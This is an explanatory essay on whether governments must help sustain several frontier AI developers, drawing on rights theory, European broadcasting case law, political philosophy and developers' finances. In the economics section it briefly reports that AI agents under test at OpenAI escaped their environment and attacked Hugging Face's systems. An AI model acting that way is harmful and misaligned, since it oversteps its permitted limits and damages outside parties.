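# Whether governments owe positive support to maintaining several frontier AI developers

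## The question and the ideas it rests on

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a few companies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three at the leading edge (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and perhaps a fourth, xAI. Other firms, behind the leaders, release models for anyone to download, a few non-profits publish everything about how they built theirs, and a small group of organisations tests what the others make. Governments buy from these bodies, regulate them and increasingly depend on them. Lawyers, economists and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether a government must also act to keep several of them operating or need only avoid hindering them.

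The dispute becomes practical when a developer gets into financial trouble. Suppose that one of four leading companies cannot pay for its next large training run. Its biggest rival offers to buy it, and its managers ask the government for a loan guarantee. The responsible official may have a few weeks to decide whether to let the firm fail, block the sale, look for another buyer, lend the money, or let the sale go through and spend the same sum on something else. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

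### Developers, open models and evaluators

A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models. The developer of a *fully open model* also publishes the training data, code and method, so that outsiders can rebuild the model or trace a fault back to the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does this with its OLMo models.

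An *independent evaluator* is an organisation that tests AI models or audits developers and is not controlled by the developer it evaluates. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the usual example. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had organisations like METR in mind when he proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside frontier companies with the access of an employee.

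That last definition depends heavily on the word "control". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, objects that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If the piece is right, neither arrangement amounts to control. But an auditor with one very large client has a reason to keep that client happy, and a definition based only on formal control doesn't account for that.

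These organisations make money in different ways, so an argument for supporting one rarely applies to the others. A frontier developer sells access to its models and can recover its costs if enough customers pay. The publisher of an open-weight model gives the model away and needs another source of income. An evaluator could charge the companies it tests, but its verdicts become less credible as it relies more on their fees.

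### Three duties

Moral philosophers often distinguish between duties to refrain and duties to help. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, observes that nobody disputes the duty not to harm others, while the existence of positive duties to give aid is controversial. If no other considerations applied, a state that left AI companies alone would have met every undisputed duty, and anyone asking for more would have a harder case to make.

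The American philosopher Henry Shue thought the two-way split was too crude. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he argued that every basic right brings three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to aid those who have lost it anyway. Honouring the right not to be assaulted, for example, means that officials do not beat people, that somebody runs a police force, and that somebody looks after the victims. Human-rights lawyers use a similar scheme. *Legal Duties*, a guide from the Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), lists duties to respect, protect and fulfil, and notes that even free speech costs the state money because it needs working courts.

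Carried over to AI, Shue's scheme gives three duties that a state might have:

- The *duty not to block* is a duty to refrain from obstructing entry or survival itself. Safety rules can raise the issue without anyone intending it. In late November 2026 Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, answered that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and startups cannot, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, recounts.
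- The *duty to protect entry* is a duty to stop private firms from shutting rivals out. A company that rents out computing power and also sells its own model could refuse capacity to a startup with a better one.
- The *duty to provide* is a duty to supply money, computing power or institutions so that alternatives exist. A public computing cluster would count, and so would a grant that keeps an evaluator open.

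Shue included among the people with a claim to aid those whom society had already failed under the first two duties. By analogy, a state that had let dominant firms squeeze out their rivals for years might owe more support than a state that had policed them, because its duty to provide would partly be a duty to make up for earlier neglect.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because Shue was writing about security and subsistence, and people do not need a fourth chatbot to subsist. To use his scheme, a defender of the duty to provide has to identify an interest of actual people that the loss of alternatives would damage, and show that it is important enough to justify the duty. Candidates include a supply of information that no single company controls, for which European media-pluralism law offers a possible precedent, and public services that do not depend on one supplier's terms.

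That should also settle to whom the state would owe the duty. A company can fairly demand that officials apply the rules to it as they do to others and judge its bid for a contract on the merits, but it is much harder to see why it should have a claim to stay in business. Citizens might have a claim to alternatives, but they have no stake in which company supplies them. If the state owed the duty to a failing developer, it would have to pay that developer. It could meet a duty to citizens by restoring their alternatives in whatever way costs least, whether through a new entrant, an open model or a public service.

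Support that would be wise differs from support the state owes, because withholding what is owed wrongs someone, while passing up a wise investment is only a mistake. The difference is easy to miss because advocates on every side write "must" for both. Most arguments about AI competition, including those from innovation and national advantage, are about what would be wise, so the measures they favor have to compete with every other good use of public money. If the state is shown to owe something, anyone who wants to refuse it has to justify the refusal, though that may still be possible. A teacher at Pomona College cautions in course notes on Shue that some duties attached to a basic right may matter less than other social goals.

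### Four terms from economics

A *public good* is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which people cannot easily be excluded. An evaluator's published method for catching a model that hides its abilities is nearly a pure public good, since any laboratory can use it without leaving less for the others. Private firms tend to supply too little of such goods, because people can benefit without paying. Paid access to a frontier model is not a public good, because the developer can cut off customers who don't pay. So the standard public-goods argument for subsidy fits evaluators and fully open models fairly well and frontier developers badly. The existence of several developers might itself be a public good, in so far as it protects everyone against the failure of one, including people who never buy anything from the others.

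An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face therefore bore part of the cost of OpenAI's test. Another developer may benefit its rivals' customers by giving them a fallback for which they pay nothing, but it may also be one more place where a test can go wrong.

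A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. In symbols, if *Q* is total output and two firms would split it into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the market is a natural monopoly when

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

for every such split, where *C* is the cost of producing a given amount. Say that training a model costs *F* and each query then costs *c*. One firm serves the market for *F* + *cQ*, and two firms with equally good models spend 2*F* + *cQ*. The second training run adds *F* to society's bill and, on these assumptions, nothing to its output. Worse for the firms, if competition drives the price of a query down to *c*, neither of them earns *F* back.

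Scholars disagree about whether AI is a natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning has the characteristics of one, even under narrow economic definitions. Goldstein and Salib reply that matching an advance six months later costs much less than making it first, so followers keep turning each advance into a commodity. If frontier training is a natural monopoly, a second developer survives only while somebody keeps paying for the duplicate *F*, and a government might do better to regulate the monopolist's prices than to fund a rival. If it is not, several developers may survive unaided, and a subsidy may achieve nothing. The case for paying developers is strongest between these extremes, where the market supports more than one firm but fewer than the public has reason to want.

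A *contestable market* is one in which the threat of entry restrains the firms already there. An AI company with no current equal would still have to keep its prices down if a newcomer could match its model within months. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, uses the telephone company AT&T to show what happens without that threat. AT&T's laboratory invented the answering machine, but the company held it back for fear of hurting its main business. Contestability matters to the official because it makes the benefits of competition depend less on the number of firms. Two developers in a market that is easy to enter may discipline each other better than five in a market that is hard to enter. However, a potential entrant can't provide immediate service to a hospital whose supplier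 has just shut down.

### A plurality or a particular firm

Sustaining a plurality means ensuring that independent alternatives exist, whereas sustaining a firm means keeping one company alive, with its owners and managers. In the case of the failing developer, either can happen without the other. If the largest rival buys it, every product may stay on sale and every employee may keep their job, but there is one fewer independent developer. If it goes bankrupt and a newcomer takes over its staff and models, the shareholders lose everything, but the number of developers stays the same.

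In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a paper for the Open Markets Institute, Scherer argues that requests for an AI bailout are attempts by powerful corporations to make others absorb the losses on their own gamble. This is an objection to sustaining a particular firm. It leaves open a programme that takes applications from any qualified entrant and eliminates the existing owners' stake in a company before public money goes in. A fair test of a proposed measure is whether the government would be equally content for the money to go to a firm that replaced the current one.

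On Corrigan's account, the value of having several developers also depends on how much their technologies differ, so a fifth company that copied the other four would add little. He worries about a "digital monoculture", an industry in which a few developers build nearly identical technologies and so share the same weaknesses. He thinks the American market already shows signs of this, because the leading firms have all pursued ever-larger language models for years.

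### The main positions

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, wants government to promote competition actively. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) proposes opening public datasets, sharing the cost of basic research among firms and building public computing clusters for researchers and startups. Frazier concedes that more laboratories at the frontier may make the worst outcomes, such as loss of control or the theft of a model, more likely. He accepts that risk because he regards stagnation under a few firms as certain, but the history he cites, of the telegraph and of drug development, is weak support for certainty. Corrigan proposes a similar programme but puts more weight on preventing large technology companies from abusing their hold over computing power and distribution. He is also more cautious about the economics, noting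 that competition increases innovation up to a point and can reduce it beyond that.

Advocates of public provision want the state to run part of the AI supply itself. The most prominent is Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who made the argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). By public AI he means publicly owned and operated layers of the technology, such as cloud infrastructure, data and model development, along with regulation like that of a public utility. Lockwood, who criticizes the proposal, quotes the full definition. Frazier also wants public computing clusters, but as a resource for private competitors. Sitaraman wants public infrastructure to provide an alternative to the private firms as well as to help their challengers.

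Supporters of non-intervention think the market is maintaining several developers without government support. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both nationalisation and softer forms of control, such as equity stakes, because he argues that officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and generally applicable rules. Chilson (2025) told Congress that competition was intense at every layer of the industry. Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now" even if some market power builds up, because the prospect of temporary profits helps pay for innovation.

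Others want a single centralised project under government direction to do the most dangerous work, so that no developer has rivals to race and fewer sites hold models worth stealing. Unlike everyone above, they see having several frontier developers as a hazard. People can support government ownership without sharing this view. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has called for a 50 per cent public stake in the large AI companies, which would still leave several developers.

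### The order of decisions

An official deciding whether to support a failing developer can save some work by taking the questions in order. She should first ask whether the state owes anyone several suppliers, since the answer determines whether she is meeting an obligation or making an investment. She then needs to estimate how many developers the market will sustain without help. If private money will keep enough of them going, she can stop there. Otherwise, she has to ask whether having more developers would be good at all, given how another one may affect safety.

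If public support would help, a government should first remove obstacles to entry, whether they come from its own rules or from the conduct of dominant firms. This usually costs less than subsidy and leaves officials less room to choose favourites. The government can then decide what to fund, considering developers, open models and evaluators separately. Before it spends any money, it has to set the terms on which the support will end. Otherwise the support may become a *backstop*, a public promise, explicit or implied, to bear a private firm's losses, or give ministers influence over what the models may say.

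## Is there a duty? Legal and moral grounds

The closest thing in law to a duty to maintain several AI developers comes from European broadcasting. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, protects the freedom to receive and impart information. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against those states, made the state responsible for media pluralism in one broadcasting case and, nineteen years later, found in another that a state had failed in that responsibility.

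### Two broadcasting cases

In 1978 a residents' association in Linz, from a development of 458 apartments and 30 businesses, applied to run an internal cable channel about its members' affairs. The Austrian authorities refused because the law allowed only the public broadcaster, ORF, to transmit. The same law blocked four other complainants, including a group that wanted to broadcast non-commercial radio in German and Slovene. The government argued that only a monopoly could keep news objective and balanced.

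In *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Austria's public broadcasting monopoly. It held that the press and broadcasters can keep the public informed only under a principle of pluralism "of which the State is the ultimate guarantor". The Court reasoned that a public monopoly restricts expression more than any other means of securing pluralism, so only a pressing need could justify one, and that Austria could have used less restrictive means, such as conditional licences.

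Austria also argued that its market was too small to sustain enough stations, so private monopolies would replace the public one. This resembles the claim that frontier AI is a natural monopoly. The judges responded that in European countries of similar size, private and public stations coexisted under rules that prevented private monopolies. A European government that wanted to license a single national AI project because the market could not support two would probably have to answer the same kind of evidence.

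The ruling required little of Austria except that it stop keeping people out of broadcasting, although "ultimate guarantor" suggests a broader duty. The court awarded the complainants costs but no damages, since nobody could know whether they would have won licences under a lawful system. Austria was also slow to open up broadcasting. According to the record of a later case on the legal database Lexploria, a ministry turned down an applicant for regional television a year after the ruling because parliament had so far legislated only for regional radio.

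Italy failed in a different way. In July 1999 its government licensed Centro Europa 7 to broadcast nationally on three frequencies covering 80 per cent of the country, but did not assign it any for almost ten years. Established channels were using the frequencies, some in breach of Italy's limits on media concentration. Italy's constitutional court ordered the channels that exceeded these limits off the terrestrial airwaves by the end of 2003, but new legislation let them stay. One beneficiary was Mediaset, the group controlled by the family of the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which intervened in the case, accuses his government in *Case Watch* of engineering these laws.

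In *Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had violated Article 10. The judges wrote that pluralism requires newcomers to have effective access to the market, so that programmes overall reflect society's variety of opinion. Having several channels and a theoretical chance to enter is not enough. A state undermines free expression if it lets a powerful economic or political group dominate the audiovisual media and put pressure on broadcasters. Besides its duty not to interfere, the state therefore has a positive obligation to create "an appropriate legislative and administrative framework to guarantee effective pluralism". The judges thought this especially desirable in a duopoly like Italy's.

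To meet that obligation, Italy should have written clear rules, kept to its own deadlines and handed over the frequencies. The court ordered it to pay the company €10 million, as MediaLaws reports in *Has the never-ending Europa 7 saga finally ended?* This compensated the company for a licence the state had made useless. The judgment did not oblige Italy to fund a broadcaster that could not cover its costs. The judges came closest to addressing public funding when they quoted a non-binding Council of Europe recommendation that states adopt "any regulatory and financial measures called for" to secure pluralism.

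The Austrian case enforced a duty not to block entry, and the Italian case added a large part of a duty to protect it. Neither established a duty to provide. The Italian facts were unusually favourable to the newcomer, because the state itself allocated the scarce input and the company had won its licence in a public tender. An AI developer mostly needs chips, electricity and capital, which governments do not ration by licence. The parallel would be close if a government awarded a startup time on a public supercomputer after an open competition and then left the machines with the firms already using them. That startup would have its own claim, based on what the government had promised it.

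The court also did not say how many broadcasters a country needs. In a later case, *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the revocation of a Moldovan channel's licence for repeatedly breaching a legal duty of political balance in its news. It also held that internal pluralism (a balance of views within one outlet) and external pluralism (the existence of various outlets) count in combination. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's note *NIT S.r.l. c. Repubblica di Moldavia*, either can make up for a lack of the other. A country might therefore meet the standard with a few balanced channels or with many partisan ones. The dissenting judges complained, in an opinion reproduced on Lexploria, that the majority seemed oblivious to two decades of change in the media.

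### Language models as media technology

Language models fall under these rulings only if they resemble broadcasting in the relevant ways. *LLMs as media technology* (Bouché, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do. It defines media technology as anything both technical and social that helps people produce, distribute or consume journalism. Newsrooms already use language models to assist with editorial work, answer readers' questions and, in some cases, write simple stories with almost no human help. The Strasbourg court has extended Article 10 from what people publish to the means they use, including satellite dishes and online platforms, and Bouché and colleagues see no reason to exclude language models.

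If Bouché and colleagues are right, a state may not arbitrarily restrict a newspaper's use of a model, and its obligation to guarantee pluralism extends to the models the press depends on. These rights belong mainly to journalists and their public. Bouché and colleagues think AI companies are unlikely to gain media-like protection for themselves, so Article 10 would give little support to a request for money from a developer in financial trouble.

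They also do not say that pluralism requires many developers. They describe cutting-edge development as an oligopoly that could reduce pluralism but need not. They care more about whether a newsroom can keep its editorial independence while using someone else's model, since hardly any news organisation trains its own (Bloomberg is the only exception they know of). They worry that developers' vague content rules will suppress lawful expression, most likely that of minorities, and that lucrative deals between developers and big publishers will put small outlets at a disadvantage.

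Another frontier developer might not help with either problem. If five companies apply the same vague rules, a newspaper reporting on extremism will get the same refusals from all of them. An open-weight model that the newspaper can adapt, or a contract that entitles it to an explanation when a request fails, might help more. A newsroom also rarely needs the most capable model. A tool that summarises parliamentary debates has to be accurate, but it doesn't need to be good at advanced mathematics. Article 10 may well support a duty to secure several independent sources of information, but those sources could include older models, open models and newspapers that use no AI at all.

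The two kinds of pluralism make counting even harder. One model can set out several political views on request, which a partisan television channel will not do, so a court might accept a small number of well-balanced models. But a developer can change overnight how its model answers millions of people, and outsiders may not notice, which is a good reason to want independent testing as well as competing developers.

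Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the obligation would have limits. States do not have to bear impossible or disproportionate burdens, as Bouché and colleagues acknowledge, and so far the court has not required any state to finance alternative communications infrastructure. The legal scholar Artūrs Kučs, in a chapter published with Pajuste's *Introduction to Part II* (2025), writes that before the court finds a positive obligation under Article 10, it weighs what kind of expression is at stake, how much it can contribute to public debate, how far it is restricted, whether the speaker has other venues, and what rights of other people count against it. He concludes that these obligations cover a limited number of situations and usually leave states wide discretion.

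The court has been cautious about internet access too. In *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Environment*, Voorhoof describes the case of Kalda, an Estonian prisoner who wanted to consult legal websites for his court proceedings. The court found that refusing him access to those sites violated Article 10, but it denied that the article creates a general obligation to give prisoners internet access. If Article 10 does not require a state to connect every prisoner to the internet, it seems unlikely to require the state to finance an AI developer's training run.

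Other European rights support a similar conclusion. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) examines the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and argues that concentration does not in itself violate human rights. He thinks the danger is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be effectively reviewed. Marciniak is a physicist and his article is a narrative review, so it has no legal authority, but the test is useful. Of its conditions, only the difficulty of replacing the provider is directly related to the number of developers. A regulator could address opacity and the lack of review without changing that number. Marciniak also points out that several models may depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier, in which case a count of developers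 overstates how independent they are.

### A permission in American law

American constitutional law mostly restrains government and seldom obliges it to help. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had repeatedly recorded signs that a man was beating his son, Joshua, but left the boy in his custody. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The majority reasoned that the guarantee of due process limits what a state may do to people but does not promise them a minimum level of safety. It recognised an exception for people whom the state holds, such as prisoners.

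If the Constitution did not oblige officials to rescue a child they had reason to think was in danger, it is very unlikely to oblige them to protect the public from depending on one AI company. But the majority also said that the people of Wisconsin could create such a duty by ordinary legislation. Congress could do the same for AI.

*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) shows how far a government may go when it chooses to act. The Associated Press, a co-operative of more than 1,200 newspapers, had by-laws that forbade members to sell news to outsiders and made it hard for a member's local competitor to join. The government sued under antitrust law, and the Associated Press replied that the suit violated the freedom of the press. The Supreme Court ruled for the government. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment rests on the assumption that the public benefits from information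 from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that freedom to publish does not include freedom to combine to keep others from publishing.

Black was explaining why the First Amendment did not protect the agency from antitrust law, though lawyers sometimes quote him as if he had established a right to diverse sources. The precedent would help the government if a dominant AI company argued that its output was speech and that competition rules therefore violated its rights. A citizen could not use it to force an unwilling government to act.

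Congress has sometimes gone further by choice. The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 exempted certain arrangements from antitrust law so that a failing newspaper could share printing and business operations with its rival while the two kept separate newsrooms. Nobody had a constitutional right to that exemption.

### Three moral arguments

A government may owe its citizens more than any court would order. Three arguments in political philosophy might support a duty to provide alternatives in AI. These arguments are about freedom and culture in general, so applying each one to AI needs its own defence.

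Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomous people are partly the authors of their own lives, and that this takes more than the absence of coercion. He imagined a man trapped in a pit, with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or a little later. Nobody is interfering with the man's choices, but they are too trivial for him to shape a life with them. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

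1. People have a weighty interest in autonomy, and autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options.
2. Where people would otherwise lack that range, the state has a duty to help secure it.
3. People who depend on one developer's models for learning, advice and work lack it.
4. Without public support, people will come to depend on one developer in this way.
5. So the state has a duty to support alternatives.

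The third premise is the weakest. Thousands of applications can run on a single model, and someone who can choose among tutors, legal assistants and design tools is not in the position of the man in the pit. Raz cared about the variety of options rather than their number, so a hundred identical houses offer less choice than a town flat and a suburban house. This agrees with Corrigan's point about developers that copy one another.

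A defender can reply that these applications share a weakness, because if the developer forbids a use, every tutor and legal assistant built on its model may lose that use on the same day. This is fair, but it shows only that people need something the developer does not control. A good open-weight model might meet that need even if it were a year behind the frontier. How much people lose by using the older model depends on the work. A year could be too long for some tasks, such as defending a computer network against attackers with newer models.

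Robert Nozick argues against the second premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that taxing people's earnings is on a par with forced labour, and that the only justified state is a minimal one that does no more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. On this view, a government may not tax a nurse's wages to give other people a better choice of AI models, however valuable the choice. Raz's answer is that citizens already owe one another the conditions of an autonomous life, so the tax makes them do what they ought to do anyway. Anyone who accepts public schools and libraries has already rejected Nozick's conclusion. The nurse can still object if her money goes to the developer's shareholders and nobody's options improve.

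Ronald Dworkin argued differently in *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985). He held that people can value only the possibilities their culture makes available through its language and its forms of art and thought, and that each generation inherited this structure and has some duty, as a matter of justice, to leave it at least as rich. He concluded that the state may, and to some extent should, support the structure's diversity and capacity for innovation. He doubted that economists could settle the right amount of support by asking what people would pay, because the culture itself forms the tastes they would be measuring.

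Extending this to AI requires the further claim that relying on a few similar models could make a culture poorer. If most students, journalists and officials draft their prose with the same two systems, some ways of writing and arguing may fall out of use. That is plausible, but there would have to be evidence that it is happening and that more developers would prevent it. A model trained carefully on Slovene literature might do more for cultural diversity than another general-purpose system trained on the same web pages as its rivals.

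Many liberals believe that a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. They may suspect that Dworkin's duty violates this neutrality, because public support for one model over another could favour the outlook its developer trained into it. Dworkin also believed in neutrality, and replied that the state should support the structure of a culture without favouring particular content. For the arts, he leaned towards general measures, such as tax relief on donations, over grants to institutions chosen by officials. The equivalents in AI would be open datasets or computing time offered on equal terms. A loan to one named developer would be much harder to defend. Even so, a government could not work out how much to spend from Dworkin's premises, because they do not establish how rich a culture has to be.

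The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers what seems to be the best of the three arguments for this purpose. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of the other's interests. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could. The argument for AI needs three premises:

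1. The state should protect people from arbitrary private power as well as from its own.
2. A developer that people cannot do without, and that can change its prices, rules or models as it likes, has arbitrary power over them.
3. People who can leave for an independent alternative are less subject to that power.

If no such alternative will exist without public help, the state has a reason to help create one. This argument doesn't require any abuse, so it applies even if the largest AI companies behave well, as they say they are trying to do. For the same reason, a hospital might reasonably worry about depending on a developer that has never failed it.

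But the ability to leave is only one protection. Pettit distinguished between giving people enough power to defend themselves and setting up an authority that stops others from interfering arbitrarily. A statute that guaranteed notice before a model is withdrawn, reasons for suspending an account and an appeal to an independent body would follow the second approach, and it would work with a single developer. Still, rules cannot supply a working model if the only developer goes bankrupt, and a regulator that depends on that developer for its own work may hesitate to punish it. The safety question includes whether AI could give a company or government enough political power to escape the rules.

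Friedrich Hayek's work provides a different objection to all three arguments. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can gather it. An official who decides which developer to keep in business is guessing which technical approach will matter in five years, and the people who know most about that are the developers asking for money.

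This is a strong objection to choosing firms, but it is also an objection to relying on a single firm. If nobody knows which approach will succeed, society has reason to want several tried, and a market with one developer may try only one. Officials still can't calculate the ideal number of developers or identify the best one, which suggests that they should prefer measures that require less knowledge. For example, officials need to know less to order a company to let customers move their data than to judge the prospects of a new model architecture.

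### When a permission becomes a duty

Taken together, the legal and moral arguments allow a state to support alternatives much more readily than they require it to. The permission becomes a duty when four conditions hold at once:

- *An important interest is at stake.* Access to independent information qualifies, as does the continuity of services on which people's health or legal rights depend. A wider choice of chatbot personalities does not.
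- *A shortfall is likely.* Without public action, the market and existing institutions would probably leave that interest unprotected. The official does not have to wait until the last alternative has gone, because a replacement may take years to build, but she needs more than a story about how it might happen.
- *An effective remedy exists.* The proposed measure would probably reduce the shortfall. Money for a second developer that rents from the same cloud provider as the first may leave a hospital exposed to the same failure.
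- *The cost is acceptable.* This includes the taxes, the other uses of the money, any added danger from the technology and the risk of giving officials influence over what people read. If a cheaper measure would protect the interest as well, the state has no duty to take the dearer one.

If any condition is missing, support may be a wise investment, but it is not a duty. The conditions are stricter in some cases than in others. A more serious interest justifies a higher cost and can justify acting on a less certain shortfall. The state's past neglect also matters, as it does in Shue's account. Italy, for example, caused most of Centro Europa 7's difficulties, so it could hardly argue that fixing them was too expensive.

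Even when a duty meets all four conditions, the state can choose how to fulfil it. In the case of the failing developer, suppose that public hospitals rely on its models and could not switch for six months. Patients have an important interest in continuity, and the shortfall is close to certain. The official may then have a duty to keep the service running for those six months, perhaps by paying an administrator to operate the existing models while the hospitals move. She does not yet have a duty to lend the company money for its next training run. She would have that duty only if someone showed her that losing the developer itself, not just its current service, would leave people without an alternative they need, and that no other firm, open model or public body was likely to provide one.

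## How many frontier developers the market will sustain

A shortfall exists when the market will sustain fewer independent developers than the public has reason to want. The current number of developers doesn't establish a shortfall, because some may be relying on investors' money and others may be about to enter. A single company's failure doesn't establish one either. If the market can sustain four developers and five have tried, one will fail, and the remaining four may be all the public needs.

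The official with the failing developer therefore has to forecast how many frontier developers will be left after the next few rounds of training. She can compare the cost of staying at the frontier with what customers spend, find out who is covering the difference, and look for signs that the leaders are moving further ahead of the rest. A developer counts in this forecast only if it trains its own models, has separate owners and could keep working if a rival closed. A company that resells someone else's model under its own name doesn't count, because it would fail if its supplier did.

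### Why the costs favour a few firms

A developer's largest expense is pre-training, the long computation that produces a general model. The developer pays for it before selling anything, and it costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a job such as drafting medical notes, costs much less, and answering a single query costs very little. Copying the model costs almost nothing, although whoever runs the copy has to pay for chips and electricity. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, attribute the industry's economies of scale to this combination of a high initial cost and a low cost for each use. The more customers a developer has, the less each must contribute to the cost of training. The same model can also check code and plan a holiday, so a developer can spread that cost over many industries.

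Training a model takes computing power, data and skilled people, all of which are easier to get for a firm that already has plenty of them. The computing power used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years. Developers kept buying more because *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, made the payoff fairly predictable. The largest technology companies have search histories, emails and videos to train on, while newcomers are losing access to data on the web. According to a survey that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. A developer can replace some of the missing data with text generated by other models, but this takes even more computing power. Researchers want to work at firms with plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave the leaders.

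### A forecast that changed within a year

In September 2023 the same two economists argued that, because of these costs, the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, and they described OpenAI as the clear leader (Vipra and Korinek, 2023, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*). They added in a footnote that a single producer would be efficient in principle but would also have market power. They expected intense competition only behind the frontier.

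By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat OpenAI's original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. The top model had only a 52 per cent chance of beating the second and a 57 per cent chance of beating the fifth. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Anthropic had briefly held first place that March, and when Google later took the lead, OpenAI won it back within about a week. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

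The cost structure had not changed that year. Followers had caught up, and Korinek and Vipra attribute the rush of entrants to the large rewards those firms expected. The two economists did not withdraw their warning. Digital platforms such as social networks also went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before a shake-out left one or a few dominant firms. The shake-out in AI may already have begun in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of developing each new model was an important reason for such deals.

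An official can infer from economies of scale that a market tends toward monopoly, but not whether or when one firm will dominate it. Two careful economists saw a single leader among AI developers, then a crowded field a year later. Before acting on a forecast of monopoly, an official should look for evidence about developers' money and customers.

### Paying for the next model

The largest sums in the industry are the capital budgets of four technology companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals their October forecasts for 2026 at $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts their third-quarter spending at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. None of these figures is audited; the annual ones are company forecasts, and the quarterly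 total is an analysts' calculation.

These budgets are also larger than what a newcomer would need to enter the market. Much of the money pays for running existing models and for data centres that the companies rent to others, including rival developers. A newcomer can rent computing power instead of building data centres, unless exclusive cloud deals prevent it. But the budgets do show how much a rich parent company can spend on a developer, and they suggest there is a limit. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the quarter, according to Business Standard, and Google's parent company plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

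Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on whether customers' payments can cover a frontier developer's costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The operating loss was $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026. American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim ones, so the 2024 and 2025 figures should be audited and the 2026 figures probably are not. Headlines about the filing reported a much larger loss of $80.7 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes most of that loss not to spending but to a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares.

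The figures in this paragraph are all unaudited, and OpenAI has shown its own to investors but not to the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to an unnamed source. It gives about $17 billion for Anthropic in the same quarter and notes that the two companies have counted revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

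The commercial lead has passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, which is good evidence that customers will switch developers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. Less than three years later, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI.

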